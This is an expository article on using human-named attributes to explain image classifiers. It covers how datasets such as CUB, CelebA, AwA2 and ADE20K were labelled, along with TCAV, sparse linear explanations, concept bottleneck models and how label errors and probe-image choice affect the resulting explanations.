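# Human-named attributes as concept labels for explaining image classifiers

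## What concept labels are and where they come from

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs the name of a class, such as a bird species, a type of room, or a grade of arthritis. The network computes its output using millions of numerical weights, and nobody can find the reason for an output by reading the weights directly. One family of methods explains the output in ordinary words by linking it to properties that people have already named and marked on pictures, such as "yellow crown" or "eyeglasses".

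A classifier might label a photograph "Blue Jay" with the explanation "blue crown, black bill". Training on only photographs and species names doesn't give a network words for crowns or bills. Someone must first list properties, including these two, and record which of them each bird in a set of photographs has. Only then can a method search the network for whatever correlates with each recorded property and attach the property's name to it.

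An *attribute* is a human-named property of an image or the object in it, such as "striped", "bald" or "black bill". An attribute becomes a *concept* when it is used to explain a classifier. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines the word more narrowly, requiring a concept to be directly relevant to the prediction. It seems better to leave that requirement out of the definition, because whether "black bill" matters to the output "Blue Jay" is usually what one wants to find out.

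A *concept label* records whether an attribute holds for an image, usually as yes or no. An *image-level label* comes from somebody looking at that single image. A *class-level label* comes from a single decision about a whole class, which the dataset's makers or users then copy to every image in the class. The two labels can differ for the same photograph. If a Blue Jay has its head tucked under its wing, an annotator looking at the picture can't see a black bill to mark, but the class-level label for "black bill" is still "yes" because Blue Jays have black bills.

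### From recognising animals to explaining networks

Computer vision researchers first used named attributes for recognition. In 2009 Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling published a method for identifying animals that the system had no training images of, a problem now known as zero-shot learning. Their dataset, Animals with Attributes, covers 50 animal classes and 85 attributes such as "furry" and "has claws". *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) lists giant panda, leopard and humpback whale among the ten classes that the dataset reserves for testing.

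The method, which *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) sets out in its comparison of such systems, starts by training one yes/no classifier per attribute on pictures of the other 40 classes. For a new picture *x*, each of these classifiers outputs a probability for its attribute. A table gives the attributes of every class, including the ones without training pictures, and the system picks the unseen class *c* whose row fits best:

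$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p(a_m^{c}\mid x)}{p(a_m^{c})}$$

Here *M* is the number of attributes, *a* with the indices *m* and *c* is the table's value for attribute *m* in class *c*, and the denominator is the frequency of that value among the training classes. Dividing by this frequency makes a match on a rare attribute count for more than a match on one that most animals share. The labels had to be class-level in this setting, because an animal without any training pictures can only be described by a row in the table.

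In a 2009 paper on describing objects by their attributes, Farhadi, Endres, Hoiem and Forsyth labeled individual images rather than whole classes. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) describes their dataset as 15,339 images from 32 classes of animals and means of transport, each marked with 64 attributes. The 2022 paper averages these labels over each class to produce a class-level table. Image-level labels can always be converted this way, but they can't be recovered from the table. Also in 2009, Kumar and colleagues used attributes to check whether two photographs show the same face. According to *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning* (2016), early work treated attributes as an aid to object recognition rather than a goal in their own right.

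Neural networks that classified images directly from pixels soon overtook attribute systems in accuracy, according to Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and attributes remained in use mainly where training images were scarce. Interest in attributes returned because these networks were so hard to understand. An early sign is in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, where Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) trained a network on face attributes and found that they could name each of the internal units most active for a test image. For one picture, the names together described a lady with bangs, brown hair, pale skin, narrow eyes and high cheekbones.

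Explanation became the main purpose a few years later. Bau and colleagues (2017) measured how closely single neurons follow labelled concepts. Kim and colleagues (2018) looked for concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activations that separate images with a concept from images without it. Koh and colleagues built concept bottleneck models, which first predict the concepts and then use only those predictions to predict the class. Much of the labelled data carried over from the older purpose. A vague or wrong attribute slightly lowers a recognition system's accuracy, but in an explanation the user reads that attribute directly.

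### How four of the main datasets were made

| Dataset | Images | What they show | Vocabulary | A label describes | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups | one image | Mechanical Turk workers |
| CelebA | 202,599 | faces of 10,177 celebrities | 40 yes/no attributes | one image | a labelling company |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 50 animal classes | 85 attributes | one class | the table of the original dataset |
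| ADE20K | 25,210 | indoor and outdoor scenes | 3,169 names of objects, materials and parts | an outlined region | one expert annotator |

The bird dataset, usually called CUB, is the standard test bed for concept-based explanation. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected photographs through Flickr's image search and had several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, filter out the unsuitable ones. They took the attributes from a website that helps birdwatchers identify species. This is a rather good source of concepts for explanation, since people had already chosen those attributes to tell birds apart. Nearly all of them describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. Belly colour, for instance, has 15 possible values, each of which is a separate yes/no attribute.

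Workers also recorded how certain they were, so users of the data can filter by certainty. *VL-Taboo* (2022), a study of models that match images with text, keeps only the attributes that a worker marked as "probably" or "definitely" present. Five workers clicked on the position of each body part and the dataset gives the median, but Koh and colleagues point out that each attribute annotation came from a single worker who was not a bird expert. Wah and colleagues themselves warned that attributes and part positions are more prone to error and personal judgement than species names.

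Much less is known about how CelebA was labeled. Liu and colleagues, who released it, write that "a professional labeling company" marked each image with 40 attributes and five facial landmarks, but give no further detail. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) looked for an account of the procedure or an estimate of its accuracy and found neither. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, based on about a dozen e-mails exchanged with CelebA's first author, that 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the work over three months. If that is right, CelebA's "Young" and "Attractive" labels record how celebrities looked to people in their twenties.

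The same paper estimates that each CelebA worker labeled about 70 images an hour, making some 50 decisions a minute, and attributes errors to this pace. Its own figures imply a much slower pace. Fifty people sharing 202,599 images over three months of eight-hour days would each label about six images an hour, making roughly four decisions a minute. The higher pace would require about a dozen workers to label each image, which the paper does not mention. The workers may therefore not have been rushed, and the cause of their errors remains unclear.

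The images in Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) have no individual attribute labels. The first version's photographs could not be distributed publicly, so *Zero-Shot Learning* gathered 37,322 new ones with free licences and kept the old classes and attribute table. The table has a row for each of the 50 classes and a column for each of the 85 attributes. Its 4,250 entries have to describe every photograph, an average of 746 per class, whereas CelebA has more than eight million separate labels. The table comes in a yes/no form and a graded form that gives the strength of the link between a class and an attribute. *Tight Lower Bounds* treats the graded values as probabilities, an interpretation that did not come with the dataset. Anyone who needs to know which attributes a particular AwA2 photograph shows has to guess. *VL-Taboo* uses a model to score how well each of the class's attributes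 fits the image and discards those with low scores, with the cut-off set so that about 20 attributes per class remain.

Of the four datasets, only ADE20K ties its labels to places in the image. For *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), a single expert outlined and named everything visible in each scene, down to parts of parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel. The annotator started without a fixed list of names and kept a dictionary, adding to it whenever something new turned up. When the dataset reached its published size, this still happened about once in every 300 outlined objects. Zhou and colleagues preferred one annotator to a crowd mainly because people choose different names when they can name things freely. The vocabulary is mostly nouns, so the attribute of a whole image is typically that it contains something, such as a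 bed or a lamp, and an explanation of the output "bedroom" would use words like those.

### What human names offer, and what they take for granted

This labelling is expensive, and some methods do without it. Sinha and Zhang describe a family of models that develop their own concepts while learning the task. These models scale easily, but their concepts have no names, so users have to work out what each one stands for. Sinha and Zhang consider this a serious loss of trust.

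Named concepts let a user read an explanation and dispute it. A birdwatcher who sees "black bill" under a photograph of a bird with a yellow one knows that the model has the bill colour wrong. In some models, the user can also correct the value. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur on a knee x-ray is an artefact of the image. She changes that entry, and the model recomputes the arthritis grade. When they simulated such corrections, replacing two of the ten predicted concept values with the recorded ones cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist, so the result holds for a user whose corrections always match those labels.

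The first assumption behind explanations that use concept labels is that the labels are true. Some labels are simply mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that for some CelebA attributes, a large share of the "yes" labels are wrong. A "no" can also mean that nobody checked. In the knee x-ray data, radiologists assessed most of the features only in patients who had shown signs of arthritis at some point. Koh and colleagues, following an earlier analysis, entered the features as absent for everyone else. In ADE20K, the annotator marked parts exhaustively in the validation images but not in the training images, so a door in a training image may well have a knob even if there is no "knob" label.

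A label also needs a single meaning, which some labels lack. When Wu and colleagues had two people label the same 1,000 CelebA faces for "Eyeglasses", the two annotators disagreed on only three, all of people with glasses pushed up on their heads. Neither annotator was wrong, because the definition didn't cover that case. In CUB, some workers called a species' belly red while others called it rufous, a reddish brown listed as a separate colour. Sharper definitions would settle both disagreements, but would help little with "Attractive". *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) lists it among ten CelebA attributes that depend on the observer's personal judgement, along with "Big Nose" and "Oval Face". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) treats "Attractive" as a record of the annotators' socially formed opinions rather than a fact about the face. An explanation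 that uses the word passes on those opinions, but its wording doesn't show this.

A model's score for "black bill" may have nothing to do with the bill, even when the label is true and unambiguous. Researchers usually check by comparing the scores with the labels on images the model has not seen, but Koh and colleagues note that a model can do well on this test by relying on an accidental regularity in the data. Sinha and Zhang report an experiment in which researchers covered the part of the image that showed the concept, and concept bottleneck models still produced scores for it. Class-level labels make this problem harder to detect. If every Blue Jay in the dataset carries the label "black bill", a model can get that label right on every jay by recognising the species from its blue crown.

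## How labelled attributes become an explanation

To get an explanation in words like "striped" or "black bill", one can search an existing classifier for those concepts or train a new one that must predict the concepts before it predicts the class. Searching leaves the classifier unchanged, which is useful if it already works well and retraining would take a lot of compute. Training a new one gives more control over how the concepts affect the output, but it requires concept labels for the training images.

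### Finding a concept in a finished classifier

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer outputs one score per class. At each layer, an image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per activation. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a direction in this space that matches a concept, then check whether moving in that direction raises the score of a class. They call the method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Their running example is whether "striped" matters for the output "zebra".

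The analyst first collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. These can come from a labelled dataset or a search engine, and the network need not have seen them before. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to identify "arms" as the most important of the concepts tested for the class "dumbbell". The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

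Next comes the question of whether the class score responds to this direction. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to concept $C$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon\, v_C\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

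where $v_C$ is the CAV. A positive value means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for this photograph. To get a whole-model explanation, Kim and colleagues compute the sensitivity for every image in the class, $X_k$, and report the share for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of images in }X_k\text{ with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of images in }X_k}$$

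If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that the concept almost always raises the classifier's output for the class, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will yield a CAV, so a high score can arise by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Their published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*.

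In the layer directly before the class scores, even a meaningless CAV can score 1. The gradient there is usually the same for every image, because each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. All images then have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, so the CAV can only score 0 or 1. A score of 1 at that layer is evidence only if repeated runs keep producing it and random CAVs don't. In one layer of the image classifier GoogleNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the significance test removed it. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

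The CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the random pictures with pictures of the related concepts. For stripes, these could be pictures of dotted and meshed textures. A high score then means that stripes count towards the class more than dots or mesh do, which is a narrower claim than that stripes matter.

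The best evidence that TCAV scores track what a network relies on comes from an experiment where the answer was known. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions, so a network that still classified the pictures well must have been using the picture itself. All four networks did so for cabs, and the picture concept had high TCAV scores in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score rose too. When 50 people looked at heat maps of the pixels that mattered for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The TCAV results are encouraging, although a caption and the object above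 it are much easier to separate than a bird's bill colour and its crown colour.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the TCAV score was rather high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. TCAV can't do this because it only measures the network.

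### A network can hold a concept without using it

TCAV involves two measurements that are easy to confuse. As Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*, the accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether the network encodes the concept at all, while the sensitivities are meant to show whether the network uses the concept for its output. Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy on held-out pictures and found that simple concepts such as colours could be read from every layer, whereas objects and people were easier to read from later layers.

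Sensitivity to a concept does not always mean that the classifier uses it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, regardless of its orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, yet "colour" passed the significance test in two of its three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the TCAV score counts only their signs, so a small, consistent sensitivity counts as much as a large one. Schrouff and colleagues instead add up the concept's effect along a path from a neutral baseline to the image, and average the resulting amounts rather than their signs. With this change, colour was no longer significant.

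Counting signs also makes scores hard to reproduce. A CAV depends on which random pictures the analyst drew. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the CAV's variance shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures, but the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink in the same way. If many images have a sensitivity close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV flips their signs, and an analyst can get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging the score over *s* independent runs reduces its variance as 1/*s*.

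Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each yes/no vote with a smooth one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1, but one near zero counts as about a half. As $\alpha$ increases, the curve gets steeper and approaches the original vote. They also argue for using all the available pictures to train a single, more stable CAV instead of dividing them among many. With either version, a single TCAV score for a borderline concept is probably weak evidence.

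### Predicting the output from the labels

A simpler way to explain a finished classifier never looks at its activations. The analyst takes images with concept labels, records the class that the classifier outputs for each, and fits a linear model that predicts this output from the labels alone. With $a_i$ for the list of yes/no labels of image $i$, and $\hat y_i$ for the classifier's output (which may be wrong), the weights $W$ minimise

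$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y_i,\,W^{\top}a_i\big)+\lambda_1\lVert W\rVert_1$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly the predicted class probabilities fit the recorded class. The last term sums the absolute values of the weights. It pushes most of them to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short.

The result is a list of weighted words. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives one for the output "bedroom" of a scene classifier. It has 37 concepts, beginning with +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee table", +1.3 for "sky" and −1.3 for "sofa". To explain the output for a single image, the analyst adds up the weights of the concepts labelled as present in it. The weights can change a good deal with a different probe dataset.

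An advantage of this method is that one can measure how much it explains. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used 112 object and part labels from ADE20K to explain a scene classifier trained on another dataset. When the classifier's outputs were grouped into "indoor" and "outdoor", six labels (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of them. A linear model using the network's own activations reproduced at best 97.7% on the same images. For 16 groups of scenes, the labels reproduced only 46.2%, compared with at best 78.0% using the activations. Even the 46.2% somewhat overstates how well the labels explain the classifier, because they reproduced 99% of the "home or hotel" outputs, which are common in ADE20K, and none for seven of the 16 groups. For a standard bird classifier, labels reproduced 26.6% of the outputs.

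A network with a low share may still use the attributes, but combine them in ways that a weighted sum can't express. A high share is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any network that is good at telling indoor from outdoor scenes will mostly give the same answers as a model that uses the labels "sky" and "ceiling", whatever features the network itself uses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues deal with the unexplained part by adding a few unnamed directions from the network's activations. Adding eight of these raised the explained share for the 16 groups to over 75%. Some of the directions seemed to match things missing from the label list, such as castle-like buildings, which suggests what to label next.

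### Building the concepts into the classifier

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its output in two stages,

$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the image into one score per concept and $f$ turns those scores into a class. As $f$ has no other access to the image, everything that affects the class must pass through the concept scores. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have exactly as many units as there are concepts, and training each unit to match the labels of one concept. In their bird model, $f$ is a single linear layer, so each species has one weight per concept and a person can read off what counts for and against it. In their knee model, $f$ is itself a small network with three layers, which has no such list of weights.

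They compare three ways of training the two stages:

- In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $f$ learns to predict the class from the recorded labels. The two stages only meet after training, when $f$ has to work with the scores from $g$.
- In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first, and then $f$ learns from the scores that $g$ outputs. This gives $f$ a chance to adapt to concepts that $g$ predicts badly.
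- In *joint* training, both learn at the same time by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i));\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i);\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

The first loss, $L_Y$, measures the error in predicting the class $y_i$, and each $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in predicting one concept label $c_{ij}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the class. If $\lambda$ is very large, joint training approaches sequential training. If it goes to zero, the model becomes a standard network, whose middle layer is not trained to match the concepts. At intermediate values, joint training can shift the concept scores away from their labels when this improves the class prediction, which is one source of leakage.

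Koh and colleagues call it an intervention when a user replaces a concept score by hand, as the radiologist did with the supposed bone spur. Besides correcting mistakes, a user can intervene to find out, for example, whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it hadn't predicted a narrow joint space. The result applies only to the model. If, as Koh and colleagues imagine, swelling goes along with arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling score could make the predicted grade more accurate, even though making a patient's knee swell wouldn't give them arthritis.

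### A worked example

Suppose a CBM distinguishes two species, the Blue Jay and the Eastern Bluebird, using three attributes. Both birds have a blue crown, but only the jay has a crest, and only the bluebird has a reddish breast. $g$ outputs a probability for each attribute, and $f$ takes a weighted sum of these probabilities. The model gets a photograph of a Blue Jay in evening light, which makes its pale breast look red.

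| Concept | Score from *g* | Weight for Blue Jay | Weight for Eastern Bluebird |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue crown | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| crest | 0.6 | 3 | −2 |
| reddish breast | 0.8 | −2 | 3 |

The score for Blue Jay is 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.1. The score for Eastern Bluebird is 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.1, so the model outputs the wrong species. The table shows that the error comes from "reddish breast", which favours the bluebird by 4.0 points, while "crest" favours the jay by only 3.0 (1.8 against −1.2). "Blue crown" adds 0.9 to both scores, so it doesn't affect which is higher.

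A user who recognises the effect of the light sets "reddish breast" to 0. The scores become 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7 for Blue Jay and 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 for Eastern Bluebird, so the output changes to Blue Jay. Correcting "blue crown" from 0.9 to 1 instead would have added 0.1 to both scores and not changed the output.

### What Koh and colleagues found

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs at a particular place in the joint, and on the CUB bird photographs with 112 attributes. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", they gave that label to all crow photographs. They kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

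| Model | Knee: error in the grade | Knee: error in the concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The knee errors are root mean square errors. Each concept's error is measured in standard deviations of that concept, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

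On the knee x-rays, predicting through the concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the standard network. On the bird images, accuracy fell, though joint training recovered most of it.

Koh and colleagues sketch a reason for such savings in a simplified case where every relationship is linear. Let the image have $d$ dimensions and the model $k$ concepts, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the target. With a large amount of training data, the avoidable error of an independent CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

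$$\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

This is close to zero when there are few concepts and they contain little noise. As the concepts get noisier, it approaches 1 and the guaranteed advantage disappears.

The bottom row of the table gives results for linear probes, which are relevant to the methods for finished classifiers. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a concept from a network's activations, much like the one that produces a CAV. Koh and colleagues trained probes on the standard networks, and the probes were clearly worse at predicting the concepts than the CBMs. The bird probes' error of 9.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because most attributes are absent from most birds. The F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the attributes that are present without reporting absent ones, was 0.77 for the bird probes and 0.92 for the CBMs.

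The comparison is a little unfair, because a CBM can adjust many layers to the concept labels, while a probe only adds one. But anyone who has to explain a finished classifier faces the same limitation. If a probe can't predict "black bill" from the activations, a TCAV score for "black bill" means little, so it makes sense to check the linear classifier's accuracy before reading the score. Koh and colleagues stress that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because an accurate probe still doesn't show how to change only what the network represents about that concept.

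Interventions worked best on the independent models, whose $f$ had learned from true labels, the same kind of input an intervention supplies. On the knees, the independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but better once all ten concepts had been replaced. In a joint knee model with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, the concept scores were so far from the true concept values that replacing them with those values slightly increased the error. Interventions were also less effective when a linear $f$ replaced the three-layer one, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. High task and concept accuracy therefore don't guarantee that corrections will help, so it seems wise to test this separately.

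In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives raw scores that can be any number, so no particular score obviously means "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each score in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They replaced related attributes together, because a user who can see the wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour. Interventions improved accuracy substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of attributes, perhaps because the groups came in random order and many were irrelevant to the bird. When they fed probabilities into $f$ instead, as in the worked example, interventions on the joint model worked better, but its error without interventions rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

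Koh and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on accidental regularities. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training, and the places were shuffled for the test. The standard network then got 62.7% of the species wrong, while the CBMs got between 48% and 50% wrong. One concept belongs to several species and so appears against several backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. But the concept errors were around 7%, about twice as high as on the original photographs, which suggests that the concept scores still depended on the background to some extent.

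The concept scores may also contain information beyond the attributes they are named after. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied their sparse linear model, which uses yes/no attribute labels, to the joint bird CBM. It reproduced only 29.4% of the CBM's outputs, barely more than for the standard bird classifier, even though the CBM works entirely through attributes. On average, only two of the ten most important attributes for a species were the same in the explanation and in the CBM's own weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the concept units also encode other information that helps identify the species.

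### Where a wrong label enters

For a CAV, the labels determine which pictures count as examples of the concept. If a plain brown horse is labelled "striped", the linear classifier is trained to put it on the striped side, which changes the CAV's direction. The random pictures usually have no concept labels, so some of them may well show stripes. Once the CAV is trained, the rest of the TCAV calculation doesn't use the labels, so it cannot reveal a labelling mistake.

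The sparse linear model depends on the labels more directly. They are its only input, so it can't use the image to make up for a missing label. If annotators often forgot to mark lamps, the weight for "lamp" reflects only the lamps they marked.

In a CBM, $g$ learns to match the labels. A few random labelling errors may average out over many images, but $g$ can learn errors that follow a pattern. In independent training, $f$ also learns from the same labels.

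Researchers also use the labels to test a CBM. The 3% concept error for the birds measures how often $g$ disagrees with the majority-vote labels, which give a crow black wings even if the photograph doesn't show its wings. If $g$ outputs "black wing" for that photograph, the output counts as correct. In the knee data, a single reader assessed most of the concepts in each x-ray. If the readers tended to miss small bone spurs, $g$ would learn to miss them too, and those misses would count as correct in the test.

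The corrections in simulated interventions also come from the dataset. Suppose the evening light had also fooled the annotator of the invented jay into marking "reddish breast" as present. The "correction" would then raise that score from 0.8 to 1, and the bluebird's lead over the jay would grow from 1.0 to 2.0.

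## Choosing the attributes and the probe images

Researchers have to choose which attributes to use and which images to label with them, and the choice often depends on what data is available. Few image collections have concept labels, so researchers who explain an already trained classifier mostly use Broden, which combines ADE20K with three other datasets and covers over 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the probe images, whether a model can learn the chosen concepts, and how many concepts people can work with.

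### One classifier, two sets of pictures

They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene and explained it twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 images from Pascal, another part of Broden. The classifier was the same both times. The sparse linear model gave these results:

| Output | Largest weights with ADE20K | Largest weights with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
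| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

They also named single neurons after the concepts that activate them, using the method of Bau and colleagues. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from ADE20K and Pascal according to the paper, and 69 according to its supplement. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Both names could be right if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, but only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both of their concepts.

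CAVs also differed. For 32 fairly common concepts, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20K vector and the Pascal vector was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Each vector still separated pictures with its concept from pictures without it well. The low similarity is a little harder to interpret, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions many different directions can separate the same pictures.

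Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images, so ADE20K provides little evidence about dogs. The two datasets also show the same kinds of scene differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, whereas ADE20K's show the whole room.

An analyst can check how well a set of probe images suits a classifier before collecting any concept labels. Following *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model on the probe images to predict the classifier's outputs from its own activations. They treated the linear model's accuracy as an upper limit on what labelled concepts could explain with those images. The accuracy was 75.7% with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, though Pascal's lower figure may partly reflect a lack of examples, since it has about half as many images. For a bird CBM probed with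 the CUB test images, which resemble the CBM's training images, the accuracy was 89.3%.

They advise using probe images that resemble the training images. The closest match is the training images themselves, but many researchers avoid them because a network's activations might be unusual on images it has already seen. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, tested this with classifiers for traffic signs and for computer-drawn trains. They trained probes on new images, on the classifier's training images and on mixtures of the two, and found no significant difference in accuracy on new images. Labelling a few hundred training images is therefore probably better than using a large existing dataset of labelled images of other things.

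### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

A concept that is hard to learn can't, on its own, explain a class that is easy to learn. Suppose a network recognised bathrooms only by their screen doors but failed to detect half of all screen doors. It would miss at least half of the bathrooms that have one. If it actually recognises nearly all of those bathrooms, it must be using something else, and "screen door" is a poor explanation even if it correlates with the output.

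To see how often this happens, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear model for each concept on the activations of a standard image network. They compared its score with the scene classifier's score for each class. The measure was average precision, which is high if the images that really show the concept come first when a model ranks all images by its score. Precision also depends on how common a concept is, so they adjusted every score to the same frequency *b*, which was 1/365 for the scenes and 1/200 for the birds. For a model that finds a share *R* of the images with the concept and wrongly flags a share *F* of the others, the adjusted precision is

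$$\frac{bR}{bR+(1-b)F}$$

The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. The adjustment for frequency makes these scores look worse than they are. At a frequency of 1/200, a model that finds 80% of the birds with an attribute and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has an adjusted precision of only 3.9%. But the class scores are adjusted in the same way and are still far higher.

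The concepts in actual explanations had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at ten scene classes and the five concepts that an existing method ranked as most important for each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

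They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, though easy concepts don't guarantee that it is. That seems too strict for explanations that add up several concepts. If five fixtures are present in every bathroom and absent elsewhere, and a network judges each one correctly 80% of the time with independent mistakes, a majority vote over the five is right 94% of the time. Real mistakes are rarely independent, since a dark photograph hides all the fixtures at once, but a class can still be somewhat easier to recognise than any of its parts.

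The comparison also favours the classes, because the scene classifier could adjust all its layers to the classes, while a concept probe only adds one layer to a network trained for another task. Using the activations of a scene network instead made no significant difference, but that network hadn't been trained on the concepts either.

A more basic objection is that a classifier may use a feature that a linear probe can't read. The network might encode "toilet" in a way that no single direction captures. Or an early layer might detect toilets and showers, and later layers merge them into evidence for "bathroom" and discard the difference. A probe on the last layer would then fail to detect the toilet even though it affected the prediction.

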